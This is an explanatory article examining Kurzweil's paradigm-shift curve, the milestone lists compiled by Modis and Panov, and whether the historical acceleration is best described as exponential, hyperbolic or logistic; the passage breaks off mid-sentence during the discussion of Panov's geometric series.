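# Has the pace of change accelerated since the Big Bang? Kurzweil's paradigm-shift curve and its critics

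## What does the accelerating-change thesis claim, and where did it come from?

The accelerating-change thesis holds that major changes in the history of the universe, of life and of human societies have followed one another at ever shorter intervals. Its best-known version comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he claimed that the rate of "paradigm shifts", by which he meant the overall rate of technical progress, was doubling about every ten years, and that the acceleration was itself speeding up.

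The essay supports this with examples. The first steps of life, such as primitive cells, took billions of years. During the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal body plans a little over 500 million years ago, major shifts took tens of millions of years. Humanlike ancestors developed over millions of years and *Homo sapiens* over hundreds of thousands. Sharp-edged tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000, a shift took only a century or two, and the World Wide Web had appeared within the decade before Kurzweil wrote. He also wrote that more technological change occurred in the nineteenth century than in the previous nine, and more in the first twenty years of the twentieth than in all of the nineteenth.

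### Terms

A milestone is an event that someone compiling a history counts as a major change, such as the first mammals or the printing press. The paradigm-shift rate is the number of milestones per year, calculated as one divided by the number of years between consecutive milestones. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gave a gap from each end of the record: two billion years from the origin of life to cells, and fourteen years from the personal computer to the World Wide Web. The later rate is about 140 million times the earlier one.

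A 140-million-fold increase is about 27 doublings, or an average of one every 150 million years over some four billion years. A ten-year doubling time can therefore describe only the most recent part of the record. If a single curve runs from the first cells to the web, its doubling time must have shrunk enormously.

An ordinary graph can't show such a range clearly, because nearly every milestone crowds against the right-hand edge. A log-log plot spreads the milestones out because each equal step along either axis multiplies the value by the same factor, usually ten. The stretch from ten years to a hundred therefore takes up as much room as the one from one billion to ten billion. Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" graph plots years before the present along the bottom and years to the next milestone up the side. The points lie near a straight line, and when one milestone is ten times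 closer to the present than another, its successor follows roughly ten times sooner.

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn introduced the term "paradigm shift" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) for a change in the basic concepts and experimental practices of a scientific discipline, and he restricted it to the natural sciences. Kurzweil uses it to mean a change in the method of solving a problem, as when computer makers went from vacuum tubes to transistors. He also applies it to events outside science, such as the arrival of upright walking.

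He also measures these shifts in more than one way. His graph shows the gaps between milestones. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), a short statement for the website Edge, several of his examples are adoption times, such as on the order of a century for the printing press and only a few years for mobile phones and the web. In the 2001 essay, he equates the rate of shifts with the overall rate of technical progress. These measures can diverge, since people might adopt new devices faster than their grandparents did without anyone inventing important ones more often.

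### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil offers his law as an explanation for the pattern. He argues that an evolutionary process uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next. Better methods bring the next stage sooner, so the rate of progress grows exponentially, or by a constant factor in each equal period. The "returns" of the process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness, also grow exponentially. Rising returns attract more money and effort, which increases the rate of exponential growth itself. Kurzweil counts both biological evolution and technology as such processes. In his view, technology continues biological evolution, since evolution produced the species that makes the tools.

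Along the way, "order" builds up, which Kurzweil defines as information that fits a purpose. In biology, that purpose is survival. Doubling the length of a recording of radiation from space adds data but no order, while a theory that ties together two unrelated ideas may be simpler than either and still add order. Kurzweil's 2004 statement gives no unit for order, so nobody can check directly whether it grows exponentially. The argument has to rely on things people can count, such as milestones or the price of computing.

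Kurzweil accepts that every method eventually runs out of room for improvement, following an S-curve of slow growth, fast growth and then levelling off. He argues that growth overall stays exponential because a new curve starts as each old one flattens. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer keep the vacuum inside. Transistors, which by about 1960 already had a strong niche in portable radios, then took over. Kurzweil calls the resources behind this growth "relatively unbounded" because they consist of the order already achieved and the variety in the surroundings. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much intelligence, but he doesn't expect growth to reach that limit this century.

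### Where the idea came from

Two older lines of thought meet in this law, one about history and one about machines.

In the first decade of the twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams wrote a chapter called "A Law of Acceleration" for his autobiography, and used the growing use of power, including coal, as a measure of progress. In the 1970s the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised a "cosmic calendar" that compresses the history of the universe into a single year, with all of recorded history in the last seconds of 31 December. The calendar is a teaching device, not a law of acceleration, but Kurzweil later used it as one of fifteen lists of milestones.

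The word "singularity" comes from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark is second-hand and doesn't specify a curve. Kurzweil quotes it and interprets it to mean that human progress is exponential, which goes further than what von Neumann said.

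The argument about machines, which doesn't require a list of milestones going back billions of years, came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. He reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor, resulting in an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote about a technological singularity in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* in 1986 and in a paper for a NASA-organised symposium in 1993. Vinge drew an analogy with natural history. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out ideas in their heads, and quicker minds would open a similar gap again. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar forecast in *Mind Children* (1988), based on the progress of robots.

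Kurzweil started on the machine side. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s, forecast machines that would greatly exceed human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. He recalls in the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* that he spent the 1990s gathering data on information technologies and refining mathematical models of their growth. He presented the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and elaborated it in the 2001 essay. In the 2005 book he set it inside a history of everything, in six epochs:

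1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology, with information in DNA.
3. Brains, with information in neural patterns.
4. Technology, with information in the design of hardware and software.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence.
6. The spread of that intelligence through the matter and energy of the universe.

Each epoch in this scheme uses the information-processing methods of the one before. Only the first four have begun, and Kurzweil still places humanity in the fourth in *The Singularity is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel. In its introduction, he also states the law more narrowly than he did in the 2001 essay, saying that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. That could be true of computer chips even if major changes in general were arriving no faster than before.

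### Three separate claims

The thesis bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

The cosmic claim is that a single accelerating curve runs from the Big Bang to the present. This goes further than the law itself, since the 2001 essay dates the acceleration from the start of evolution on Earth, and the "Countdown" graph also begins with life. The six epochs extend the story back to the beginning of the universe, but they fit the claim badly because the intervals between the early milestones get longer. Kurzweil says atoms formed a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang, molecules a few million years later, and life billions of years after that.

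The historical claim is that change, first in life and then in technology, has accelerated since life began. Kurzweil supports this with lists of milestones, and he says the trend does not depend on his selection because lists from encyclopaedias, museums and other authors show it too. That defence works only if the compilers did not share a habit of dividing the recent past more finely than the distant past.

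Kurzweil forecasts that the acceleration will continue. He expects growth rates to look almost vertical before the middle of this century, though they would stay finite, and he calls the resulting break with earlier human history the Singularity. A past trend cannot establish this forecast without a cause that will keep operating. Conversely, Good's argument about self-improving machines could be right even if the milestone curve reflected only the preferences of the people who compiled it.

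### Twenty thousand years of progress

In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and that the first 100 years' worth would take only 25 calendar years. Critics and admirers have repeated the 20,000-year figure ever since. The calculation below checks both numbers using only the ten-year doubling time. It is an independent reconstruction, not Kurzweil's own.

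Let the rate in the year 2000 be one year of progress per calendar year. If it doubles smoothly every decade, the rate *t* years later is 2^(*t*/10). Adding this up over *T* years gives

progress = (10 / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/10) − 1),

where ln 2 is about 0.693, so that the first factor is about 14.4. For a century the result is about 14,800 years of progress. For 25 years it is about 67.

Kurzweil's figures follow if one counts every year of a decade at the rate reached only at the decade's end. The century then yields 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years, and the first 25 years yield 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. His other numbers fit the same method. In 2004 and 2005 he put the whole twentieth century at 20 years of progress, though he had said 25 in the 2001 essay and in *The Singularity*, a talk for Edge. Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of a talk he gave that year, gives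 10,000 years of change for the next 90 years.

| Period | Smooth doubling | Each decade at its closing rate | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | 14.4 | 20 | 20 (earlier 25) |
| 2000–2025 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 years from 2000 | 7,400 | 10,220 | 10,000 |
| 2000–2100 | 14,800 | 20,460 | 20,000 |

*Years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.*

The difference hardly damages Kurzweil's claim, which he hedged with "on the order of". On either count, the twenty-first century brings about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024. The doubling time matters far more. If it is 9.5 years instead of ten, the smooth total for the century rises to about 20,200. At 15 years the total drops to about 2,200, and at 20 years to about 900. Kurzweil's examples do not settle which doubling time is right. In one of them, 1900–1920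 saw more change than the whole nineteenth century, which fits a doubling time of just under twenty years. Kurzweil cites his models for the ten-year figure.

Retelling has also changed the claim. The Long Now Foundation summary equates progress in the next century with that of "the last 20,000 years", which is a much weaker claim than 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. If the rate had always doubled every decade, all progress before 2000 would equal 14.4 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and the following ten years would have produced the same amount.

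In another illustration, Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate would take 14 years, and the next 20 only seven. These figures only roughly match a rate that doubles smoothly every decade, which gives 12.5 and 6.6 years. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, continues the sequence with "and so on" and objects that the reasoning soon becomes absurd. If every 20-year block of progress took half as long as the one before, the series 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. If the rate instead doubles every decade, the third block takes 4.5 years and the fourth 3.4, and total progress is finite at every date.

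A "year of progress" is harder to define. *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, took it to mean an advance in human knowledge, understanding or well-being, and judged the 20,000-year figure "wildly wrong" on that reading. Counting milestones gives the phrase a more definite meaning. If milestones in 2000 were fourteen years apart, like the personal computer and the web, smooth doubling of their rate implies more than a thousand equally important ones before 2100, with one every five days by the end of the century. Kurzweil concedes that unenhanced people could not keep up, but he expects the trend to continue because most thinking would by then be nonbiological.

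## How were the lists of milestones made?

Kurzweil drew the two "Countdown to Singularity" charts in his 2005 book from a set of events he chose himself. The log-log version on page 17 shows the points in a nearly straight line. The version on page 18 uses an ordinary scale for the time before the present, so the gaps between events seem to shrink slowly for billions of years and then drop sharply at the right-hand edge.

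A milestone's height on either chart is the time until the next milestone. Adding an event between two others would split the gap between them and lower the curve at that point, so it matters who chose the events and how.

In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), the Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev called the source of these events "entirely obscure". Kurzweil's website does have a page of references for the charts, *Countdown to Singularity*. They range from a 1999 paper on carbon particles in Greenland rocks more than 3.7 billion years old to a pictorial history of the wheel and the Computer History Museum's timeline. The page doesn't match the references to particular milestones or give the dates Kurzweil took from them, so nobody could reliably rebuild the chart from it.

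Kurzweil added two charts to show that the trend did not depend on his own selection. One showed fifteen lists, most of them by other people, and the other condensed such lists into 27 "canonical milestones". The data for both came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting firm and does not believe in Kurzweil's Singularity.

### Modis's procedure

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) wanted to measure how complexity had grown since the Big Bang. He first used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said the choice could be biased, so he looked for lists that other people had made.

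Modis gathered twelve lists from websites, books and correspondence. They included Sagan's cosmic calendar, timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and a *Scientific American* article on the early universe by the physicists John Barrow and Joseph Silk. Another came from a 1991 symposium on the history of life at the University of California, Los Angeles. Paul Boyer, a biochemist and Nobel laureate, sent him 25 milestones. Modis left out the last two, human devastation of the environment and the disappearance of humans, as futuristic. He then added a thirteenth list of his own, partly because he needed events from the twentieth century, which the other compilers had neglected. The lists range from 12 to 47 events.

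Modis next needed a common scale for events as different as the Cambrian explosion and the acquisition of speech. He defined the importance of a milestone as

importance = complexity added × years to the next milestone.

He reasoned that an event matters more if it brings a bigger jump in complexity, or if the world stays unchanged for longer afterwards. He then assumed that all milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is a constant, their shared importance, divided by the time until the next milestone.

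He defended the assumption by arguing that the lists contain only the largest events, whose importance should vary little around a high average. He also argued that a short list could capture most of the complexity, citing Pareto's rule of thumb that a fifth of the items account for four-fifths of the total.

Modis's procedure never measures complexity. It scores a milestone higher only because the next one comes sooner. In his final list, 570 million years separate the first multicellular life from the next milestone, and 125 years separate the Industrial Revolution from the one after it. The formula implies that the Industrial Revolution added about 4.6 million times as much complexity as multicellular life did. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) reports a different objection from Kurzweil, that complexity sometimes falls between milestones, as in a mass extinction, even while the gaps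 get shorter. Modis replied that extinctions make room for new species, and that by the next milestone the world is more complex than it was before the extinction.

Some lists included many more events than others for the same period. Modis scaled the lists so that each contributed the same total complexity over the same stretch of time, so an event in a crowded list counts for less than one in a sparse list.

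Finally, Modis merged the lists. He reports 302 dates, although the lists in his appendix add up to 283. He sorted the dates into a histogram whose buckets get wider further back in time, choosing the widths so that each bucket contained one cluster of dates. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of a canonical milestone and the spread around the peak as its margin of error. Where a peak contained a single date, as happened in the last hundred years, he assigned it the average error. This produced 28 milestones, beginning with the Big Bang. Kurzweil dropped the Big Bang and plotted the other 27, beginning with the Milky Way.

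The choice of buckets matters a great deal because, if each bucket yields one milestone and older buckets are wider, older milestones will generally be further apart whatever events the buckets contain. Modis says his choice was not arbitrary, because the pattern became obvious when he plotted the dates on several ordinary graphs. The method works only if the dates were already clustered before he drew the buckets.

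### Panov's list

Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled a similar list at almost the same time. Korotayev corresponded with both men and concluded that neither had known of the other's work. Panov called his events "biospheric revolutions" and counted 20 of them, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

Panov's Russian article of 2005 cites 30 works. Russian scientists wrote 18 of them, nine are translations into Russian, and only three are in English. None is among Modis's sources. His English version of the same year adds some articles from *Britannica*, which Modis also used, so Korotayev worked from the Russian version.

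| Modis's milestone | Years ago | Panov's nearest event | Years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way, first stars | 10 billion | – | – |
| Life on Earth, solar system, oldest rocks | 4 billion | Origin of life | 4 billion |
| Cells with nuclei, sex, oxygen in the air | 2 billion | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion |
| Cambrian explosion, land plants, first reptiles | 430 million | Cambrian explosion | 590–510 million |
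| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | Reptiles take the lead on land | 235 million |
| Asteroid collision, first primates | 54.6 million | Dinosaurs die out, mammals take the lead | 66 million |
| First stone tools, first humans | 2.2 million | First stone tools | 2–1.6 million |
| Domestication of fire | 325,000 | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000–600,000 |
| Rock art | 35,800 | Upper Palaeolithic revolution | 40,000 |
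| Techniques for starting fire | 19,200 | – | – |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | Neolithic revolution | 12,000–9,000 |
| Renaissance, printing, scientific method | 539 | Printing, manufacture | 550–450 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | Steam and electricity | 170–160 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | Information revolution | 50 |

*Fourteen of the 27 canonical milestones, with dates as Korotayev gives them, counted back from about 2000.*

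The origin of life is the only milestone with more or less the same name and date in both lists. Both also have a milestone at 1950, but Modis lists DNA, the transistor and the Cold War, while Panov lists the movement of workers in industrial countries into information and services. Farming, cave art and the Renaissance roughly match. The Cambrian explosion has the same name in both lists, but its dates are more than 80 million years apart.

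Korotayev finds the correspondence between Modis's and Panov's lists "really weak" for most of the time between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven. Panov leaves out the first flowering plants, the first orangutan and the branching of human DNA types. He dates fire about twice as far back as Modis does.

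Korotayev's verdict is slightly too harsh, since both lists include the end of the dinosaurs, the separation of the human line from the apes, and the first stone tools. For each of Panov's seven dates, Modis also has one within about 30 per cent. Some closeness would be expected by chance, because Modis's ten dates in this stretch are on average a factor of 2.2 apart, so a date picked at random would usually fall within a factor of 1.5 of one of them.

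Two compilers can also share assumptions without sharing sources. Panov's early revolutions largely follow the boundaries of the geological time scale, such as the beginnings of the Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras, and Sagan's calendar, which Modis used, refers to the same boundaries. Panov and Modis then both list stone tools, farming, writing, classical antiquity, the fall of Rome, printing and steam. Korotayev fitted curves to the two lists and takes their close agreement as a sign that the pattern is real. But people who learned the same outline of history from different textbooks might also produce similar lists.

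### How independent are the fifteen lists?

Modis complained that Kurzweil had presented his data as evidence from fifteen independent sources. Thirteen of the fifteen were lists from the 2002 paper. The fourteenth was a list by Richard Coren. A reviewer of that paper had told Modis about Coren's book on evolution. Coren counted his last two dates back from 2140, so his list dates digital computing to 195 years ago. The fifteenth was an average that Modis had made from the first thirteen, so it could not confirm them.

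Modis also conceded that two of the thirteen lists were not independent. One was his own, which he described as guesses. The other was Boyer's, which arrived without dates, so Modis added them with the other lists at hand. The dates he added for "first humans" and "widespread use of stone tools", 2.6 million and 1.7 million years ago, are exactly the same as those in Sagan's calendar.

Modis notes in the appendix to the 2002 paper that he also assigned the precise years for Sagan's calendar and the museum's timeline, although both sources had already placed their events in time. Counting those for Boyer's list and his own, he supplied 115 of the 283 printed dates. The UCLA list and a list of human milestones by the anthropologist Phillip Tobias both come from the same book. Some of the sources were also weak. Modis later recalled that one was a class assignment a biology professor had posted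 online, which had since disappeared.

Modis's influence is greatest at the recent end of the curve. Seven of the thirteen lists contain nothing from the last 30,000 years, except for a present-day entry in two of them. Apart from such entries, all six dates in the last three centuries come from Modis. Four are in his own list, and he assigned the other two to Boyer's events. The chart of fifteen lists therefore depends almost entirely on one person for the period that matters most to Kurzweil's forecast.

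Only Sagan's calendar covers the whole period from the Big Bang to the present with dates of its own, and its format distorts them. A calendar day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475. Sagan's entries come roughly 40 million years apart from the start of the Cambrian to the first hominids, and roughly 500 years apart from the first Egyptian dynasties to the present. Modis remarked that Sagan seemed to report on each time bucket in turn. The most complete list therefore shows no acceleration for nearly five thousand years, but this is not evidence against acceleration, because the calendar's units produced the even spacing.

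### Why unlike events share a milestone

The clustering produced some odd combinations. One canonical milestone, at 430 million years ago, covers the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. In Sagan's calendar alone, these events run from 570 million to 330 million years ago. Another milestone combines the formation of the solar system with the origin of life.

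In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that each date is generally the average of a cluster of events, which is why the asteroid collision appears too recent. His own list and three others put the extinction of the dinosaurs at 65 or 66 million years ago. The cluster also includes the early primates and the spread of mammals, which have later dates, so its average is about 55 million years ago.

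Averaging also hides how much the compilers disagreed. *Homo sapiens* appears 100,000 years ago in Barrow and Silk's list, 500,000 years ago in Tobias's and 1.7 million years ago in one by the biochemist David Nelson. The canonical date is 555,000 years ago. Dates for the control of fire range from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago. The astronomer Jean Heidmann's book *Cosmic Odyssey* gave a date of 40,000 years ago for the invention of writing, eight times the age in Modis's own list. In the museum's timeline, as Modis dated it, anatomically modern humans appear only 15,000 years ago, which may be a slip for 150,000.

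Modis acknowledged that his error estimates did not properly account for disagreements between the lists or for the assumption that all milestones are equally important. The canonical chart shows a single point even where the underlying lists may differ several-fold.

### A narrowing subject

The first eight canonical milestones concern the galaxy, the Earth and life in general. The remaining 19 concern apes, humans or human societies. The list has no separate milestone for anything that happened to any other branch of life in the last 50 million years. Panov's list narrows in the same way from about 22 million years ago.

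Three of Modis's thirteen lists cover only primates and human ancestry, and one of these consists entirely of 14 species, from *Ardipithecus ramidus* to *Homo sapiens*. Modis later noted that most of his compilers covered only the period of their own discipline, which gave the milestones uneven weights. In his 2002 paper he had openly accepted the human viewpoint and argued that, in a way, it was the only one that counted.

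The subject narrows again once writing appears. The canonical list goes from Egypt and Mesopotamia to the Greeks and the Buddha, and then to Indian arithmetic, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests. From the Renaissance onwards, the named events are mostly European and North American. Sagan's calendar also mentions the Olmecs, the Maya and Song China, which the canonical descriptions omit.

The curve plots gaps between milestones in the history of all life alongside gaps in the history of one species, and then of a few societies. A shorter gap may mean that change sped up, but it may also mean that the compiler had moved to a smaller subject with better records.

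### Do better dates change the curve?

Several of the dates are wrong by current standards. The most striking error is the date for techniques of starting fire, 19,200 years ago. In 2025, archaeologists at Barnham in eastern England reported evidence that people were making fire there about 400,000 years ago.

Part of the error in the list may be clerical. Korotayev dates fire-starting to 19,200 years ago and agriculture to 11,000. A 2003 magazine article by Modis has them the other way round, which Korotayev treats as a misprint. But Modis used the same order again in 2012, and his raw data support it. Sagan's calendar puts agriculture 40 seconds before midnight, or 19,000 years ago, and "Techniques for starting fire" appears only in Modis's own list, at 10,000 years ago. In Modis's order, farming comes about 8,000 years too early and the date for fire-making is even further off.

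Other entries need smaller corrections. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, but the canonical list of 2012 gives its age as 15.5 billion. Archaeologists have found stone tools 3.3 million years old at Lomekwi in Kenya, well before the list's date of 2.2 million years ago. Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco put early *Homo sapiens* at about 300,000 years ago, much later than the list's 555,000.

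The published dates of the 27 milestones give 26 gaps. On a log-log plot of gap against milestone age, a straight line fitted to these gaps has a slope of 0.99, which means that the gaps shrink almost exactly in proportion to the age of the milestones. On average, the wait for the next milestone is about half the milestone's age.

Now move five of them:

- the Cambrian explosion to 530 million years ago, the date in Modis's own list
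- the asteroid collision to 66 million
- the first stone tools to 3.3 million
- fire-making to 400,000
- *Homo sapiens* to 300,000

The slope is still 0.99, but the points scatter about twice as widely around the line, mainly because the dates of fire-making, the domestication of fire and *Homo sapiens* now fall within 100,000 years of one another.

Wrong dates barely move the line because the plot covers more than eight powers of ten. A date that is off by a factor of two shifts its milestone by less than a third of one power. Such errors are therefore a weak objection to the overall shape of the curve, though they count against any claim that the milestones follow it very precisely.

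For the most recent milestones, the uncertainty is about which events belong on the list. Better dating can't settle that, since historians already know when the transistor and the internet appeared. Modis lists nothing between 1950 and 1995, a gap of 45 years. If he had counted the 1969 Moon landing, the gap after 1950 would have been 19 years.

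## Is the curve exponential, hyperbolic or logistic?

Kurzweil, Korotayev and Modis have all worked with the same canonical milestones but describe the curve differently. Kurzweil calls the growth exponential or double exponential, Korotayev calls it hyperbolic, and Modis calls it logistic and now about halfway to its ceiling. The choice matters because exponential growth continues forever but is finite at any given date, hyperbolic growth becomes infinite on a particular date, and logistic growth levels off.

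### The growth equation

A short equation covers most of these cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity that grows, such as the number of milestones per year, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly A's growth depends on its size.

When p = 1, A grows at a rate proportional to its size. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of an animal population, in which twice as many animals produce twice as many young. The solution is A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value. A doubles every 0.693/k years, however large it gets.

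For any other p, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. With p = 1/2, that factor is about 1.41, so A keeps growing but falls further behind an exponential. With p = 2, the factor is one half, as in the ever-halving blocks of progress that Bess objected to. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, which ends in a mathematical singularity.

The general solution for p other than 1 is

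A = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p)).

When p is below 1, the bracket and A both grow forever. When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero after A₀^(1−p)/((p−1)k) years, and A, which is one divided by a positive power of the bracket, becomes infinite.

*Financial bubbles* (2014) gives the example of a population of two that initially grows by 2 per cent a year, with the growth rate doubling each time the population doubles. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and the population becomes infinite after 69.3 years. If the growth rate instead rises smoothly in proportion to the population (the case p = 2), the population becomes infinite after 50 years.

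An exponent only slightly above 1 still produces a singularity, but later. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n and found that a quantity starting at 1 follows (n/(n−t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 therefore gives a singularity at t = 1, and an exponent of 1.01 gives one at t = 100. Moravec recalled being surprised that an exponent as low as 2 was enough.

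In the *SingularityisNear Appendix*, the mathematical appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil gives the same equation for the growth of knowledge and shows that any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity. He rejects that outcome because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite. Korotayev is therefore a little unfair to suggest that Kurzweil overlooked the mathematics, although Kurzweil does not apply it to his milestone charts.

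### Double exponential and logistic growth

Kurzweil prefers double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. It outpaces every ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date. Ord discusses such growth in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where he argues that growth faster than exponential need not lead to a singularity.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil derived double exponential growth for computing. He assumed that computer power is proportional to knowledge about building computers, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computer power. Those assumptions alone give p = 1 and ordinary exponential growth. He then added spending on computing, which itself grows exponentially, so that

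dW/dt = ke^(ct)W,

where W is knowledge and c is the growth rate of spending. The logarithm of W then grows exponentially, as he wanted. The solution printed in the essay is wrong, however. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly than a double exponential. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century computers is a genuine double exponential.

Logistic growth needs a ceiling, M, and its equation is

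dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M).

While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. A grows fastest in absolute terms at half the ceiling, which is the inflection point. After that, growth slows and A approaches M.

Two kinds of graph help to tell the curves apart. A semi-log plot has a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary time axis. A log-log plot of the milestones has two logarithmic axes, with time measured backwards from a fixed date.

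| Curve | Formula | On a semi-log plot | On a log-log plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | A₀e^(kt) | Straight line | Nearly level close to the date, plunging in the distant past |
| Double exponential | A₀e^(be^(ct)) | Curve that bends upwards | High close to the date, then a drop to a level floor |
| Hyperbolic | C/(t* − t) | Curve that becomes vertical at t* | Straight line, if t* is the fixed date |
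| Logistic | M/(1 + e^(−k(t−t₀))) | Straight line that bends over and levels off | Level, then plunging like the exponential |

*The four curves, with A as the rate of milestones. The symbols b, c, k, C and M are constants; t\* is the date of the singularity and t₀ the date of the inflection point.*

Kurzweil's charts show the time between milestones instead of their rate, which turns the curves upside down but leaves straight lines straight. His points on the log-log chart lie near a straight line, so the table favours a hyperbola.

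### Why a ten-year doubling time cannot fit

Kurzweil's ten-year doubling time fails when extended back a few centuries. A thousand years contain a hundred decades, so the rate in the year 1000 would have been 2^100, or about 10^30, times lower than in 2000. If milestones were 14 years apart in 2000, the wait for the next one in the year 1000 would have been about 2 × 10^31 years, a billion trillion times the age of the universe. In Modis's list, the gap around that time, between the fall of Rome and the Renaissance, is about 900 years. Steady doubling every decade would also allow only about one milestone in all of history before 2000.

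A longer doubling time fits no better. The average from the first cells to the web, 150 million years, would mean that the rate of change had risen by only about a third since the dinosaurs died out.

Kurzweil said only that the rate was "currently" doubling every decade, not that it always had. But a double exponential doesn't fit either. If the rate was doubling every ten years in 2000 and had risen 140-million-fold since the first cells, as his examples imply, then its growth rate must double about every 190 years. Nearly the whole rise would fall within the last millennium, and in the year 1000 milestones would still have been more than a billion years apart.

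On a hyperbolic curve, the rate of change is C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and t* is the date at which the rate becomes infinite. The rate doubles whenever the time left before t* halves, so the doubling time is half the time left. With 1,000 years to go, the doubling time is 500 years, and with 100 years to go it is 50.

| Year | Years left before 2029 | Doubling time on the hyperbola | Years to the next milestone on the hyperbola | The same wait if the rate had always doubled every ten years |
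|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 29 | 14.5 | 14 | 14 |
| 1900 | 129 | 65 | 63 | 14,000 |
| 1000 | 1,029 | 515 | 500 | 2 × 10^31 |
| 8000 BC | about 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,900 | about 10^302 |

*Calculated from Korotayev's curve for Modis's list, 2.054/(2029 − t).*

The hyperbola also explains why a ten-year doubling time could look plausible in 2001. Its doubling time reaches ten years in 2009, 20 years before the curve becomes infinite. Kurzweil's figure fairly describes the curve at that point, but his calculation of 20,000 years of progress in a century assumes that the doubling time stays at ten years.

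### Korotayev's two hyperbolas

Korotayev converted the gaps into milestone rates, as Panov had done before him. He then plotted the rates against the time left before an unknown date and used least squares, a method that minimises the total squared error, to find the date that gave the best curve. For Modis's list he obtained

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003,

with an R² of 0.9989. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. For Panov's list he obtained

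rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01,

with an R² of 0.9991. The exponents are so close to 1 that he treated both curves as simple hyperbolas. Whether such high values prove anything depends on what other lists of events would give.

In the growth equation, these curves have p = 2. The rate increases at a speed equal to its square divided by about two, so doubling the rate makes it climb four times as fast. The rate rises tenfold each time the time left before the singularity falls by a factor of ten. Korotayev illustrates this with the constant rounded to two. In 1829, 200 years before the singularity, milestones came about once a century. In AD 29, 2,000 years before it, they came about once a millennium, and two billion years ago they came about once every billion years.

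The singularity date depends on far fewer events than the curve's overall shape does. Moving the date from 2029 to 2000 would shorten the time from the invention of agriculture to the singularity by less than 0.3 per cent, far too little to affect the fit, but it would shorten the time from 1950 by more than a third. The last few milestones therefore determine the date, and for these Modis had to rely most on his own choices.

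Korotayev does not expect the rate to become infinite. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024), he says he would not take the close agreement between the fitted dates too seriously. He interprets the singularity as a sign that growth is about to pass an inflection point and slow down. On that view, growth that has been hyperbolic so far will follow a logistic curve from here on.

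### Panov's shrinking phases

Panov described the same pattern without using rates. In Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, he numbered his revolutions from zero, starting with the origin of life, and placed revolution n at

t_n = t* − T/α^n.

T is the length of the whole process, about four billion years, and α is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the one before. Fitting the formula to his list gave α = 2.67 ± 0.15, with a limit date t* of 2004 ± 15 years. Other writers had found similar factors. In 1996, the economist Graeme Snooks proposed 3 for the growth of life. The physicist Sergei Kapitza suggested 2.5 to 3 for human evolution.

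Panov's formula allows infinitely many phases in a finite time because their lengths form a geometric series. The first phase in his list, from the origin of life to the oxygen crisis, lasted 2.5 billion years. If each later phase is 2.67 times shorter, the total is

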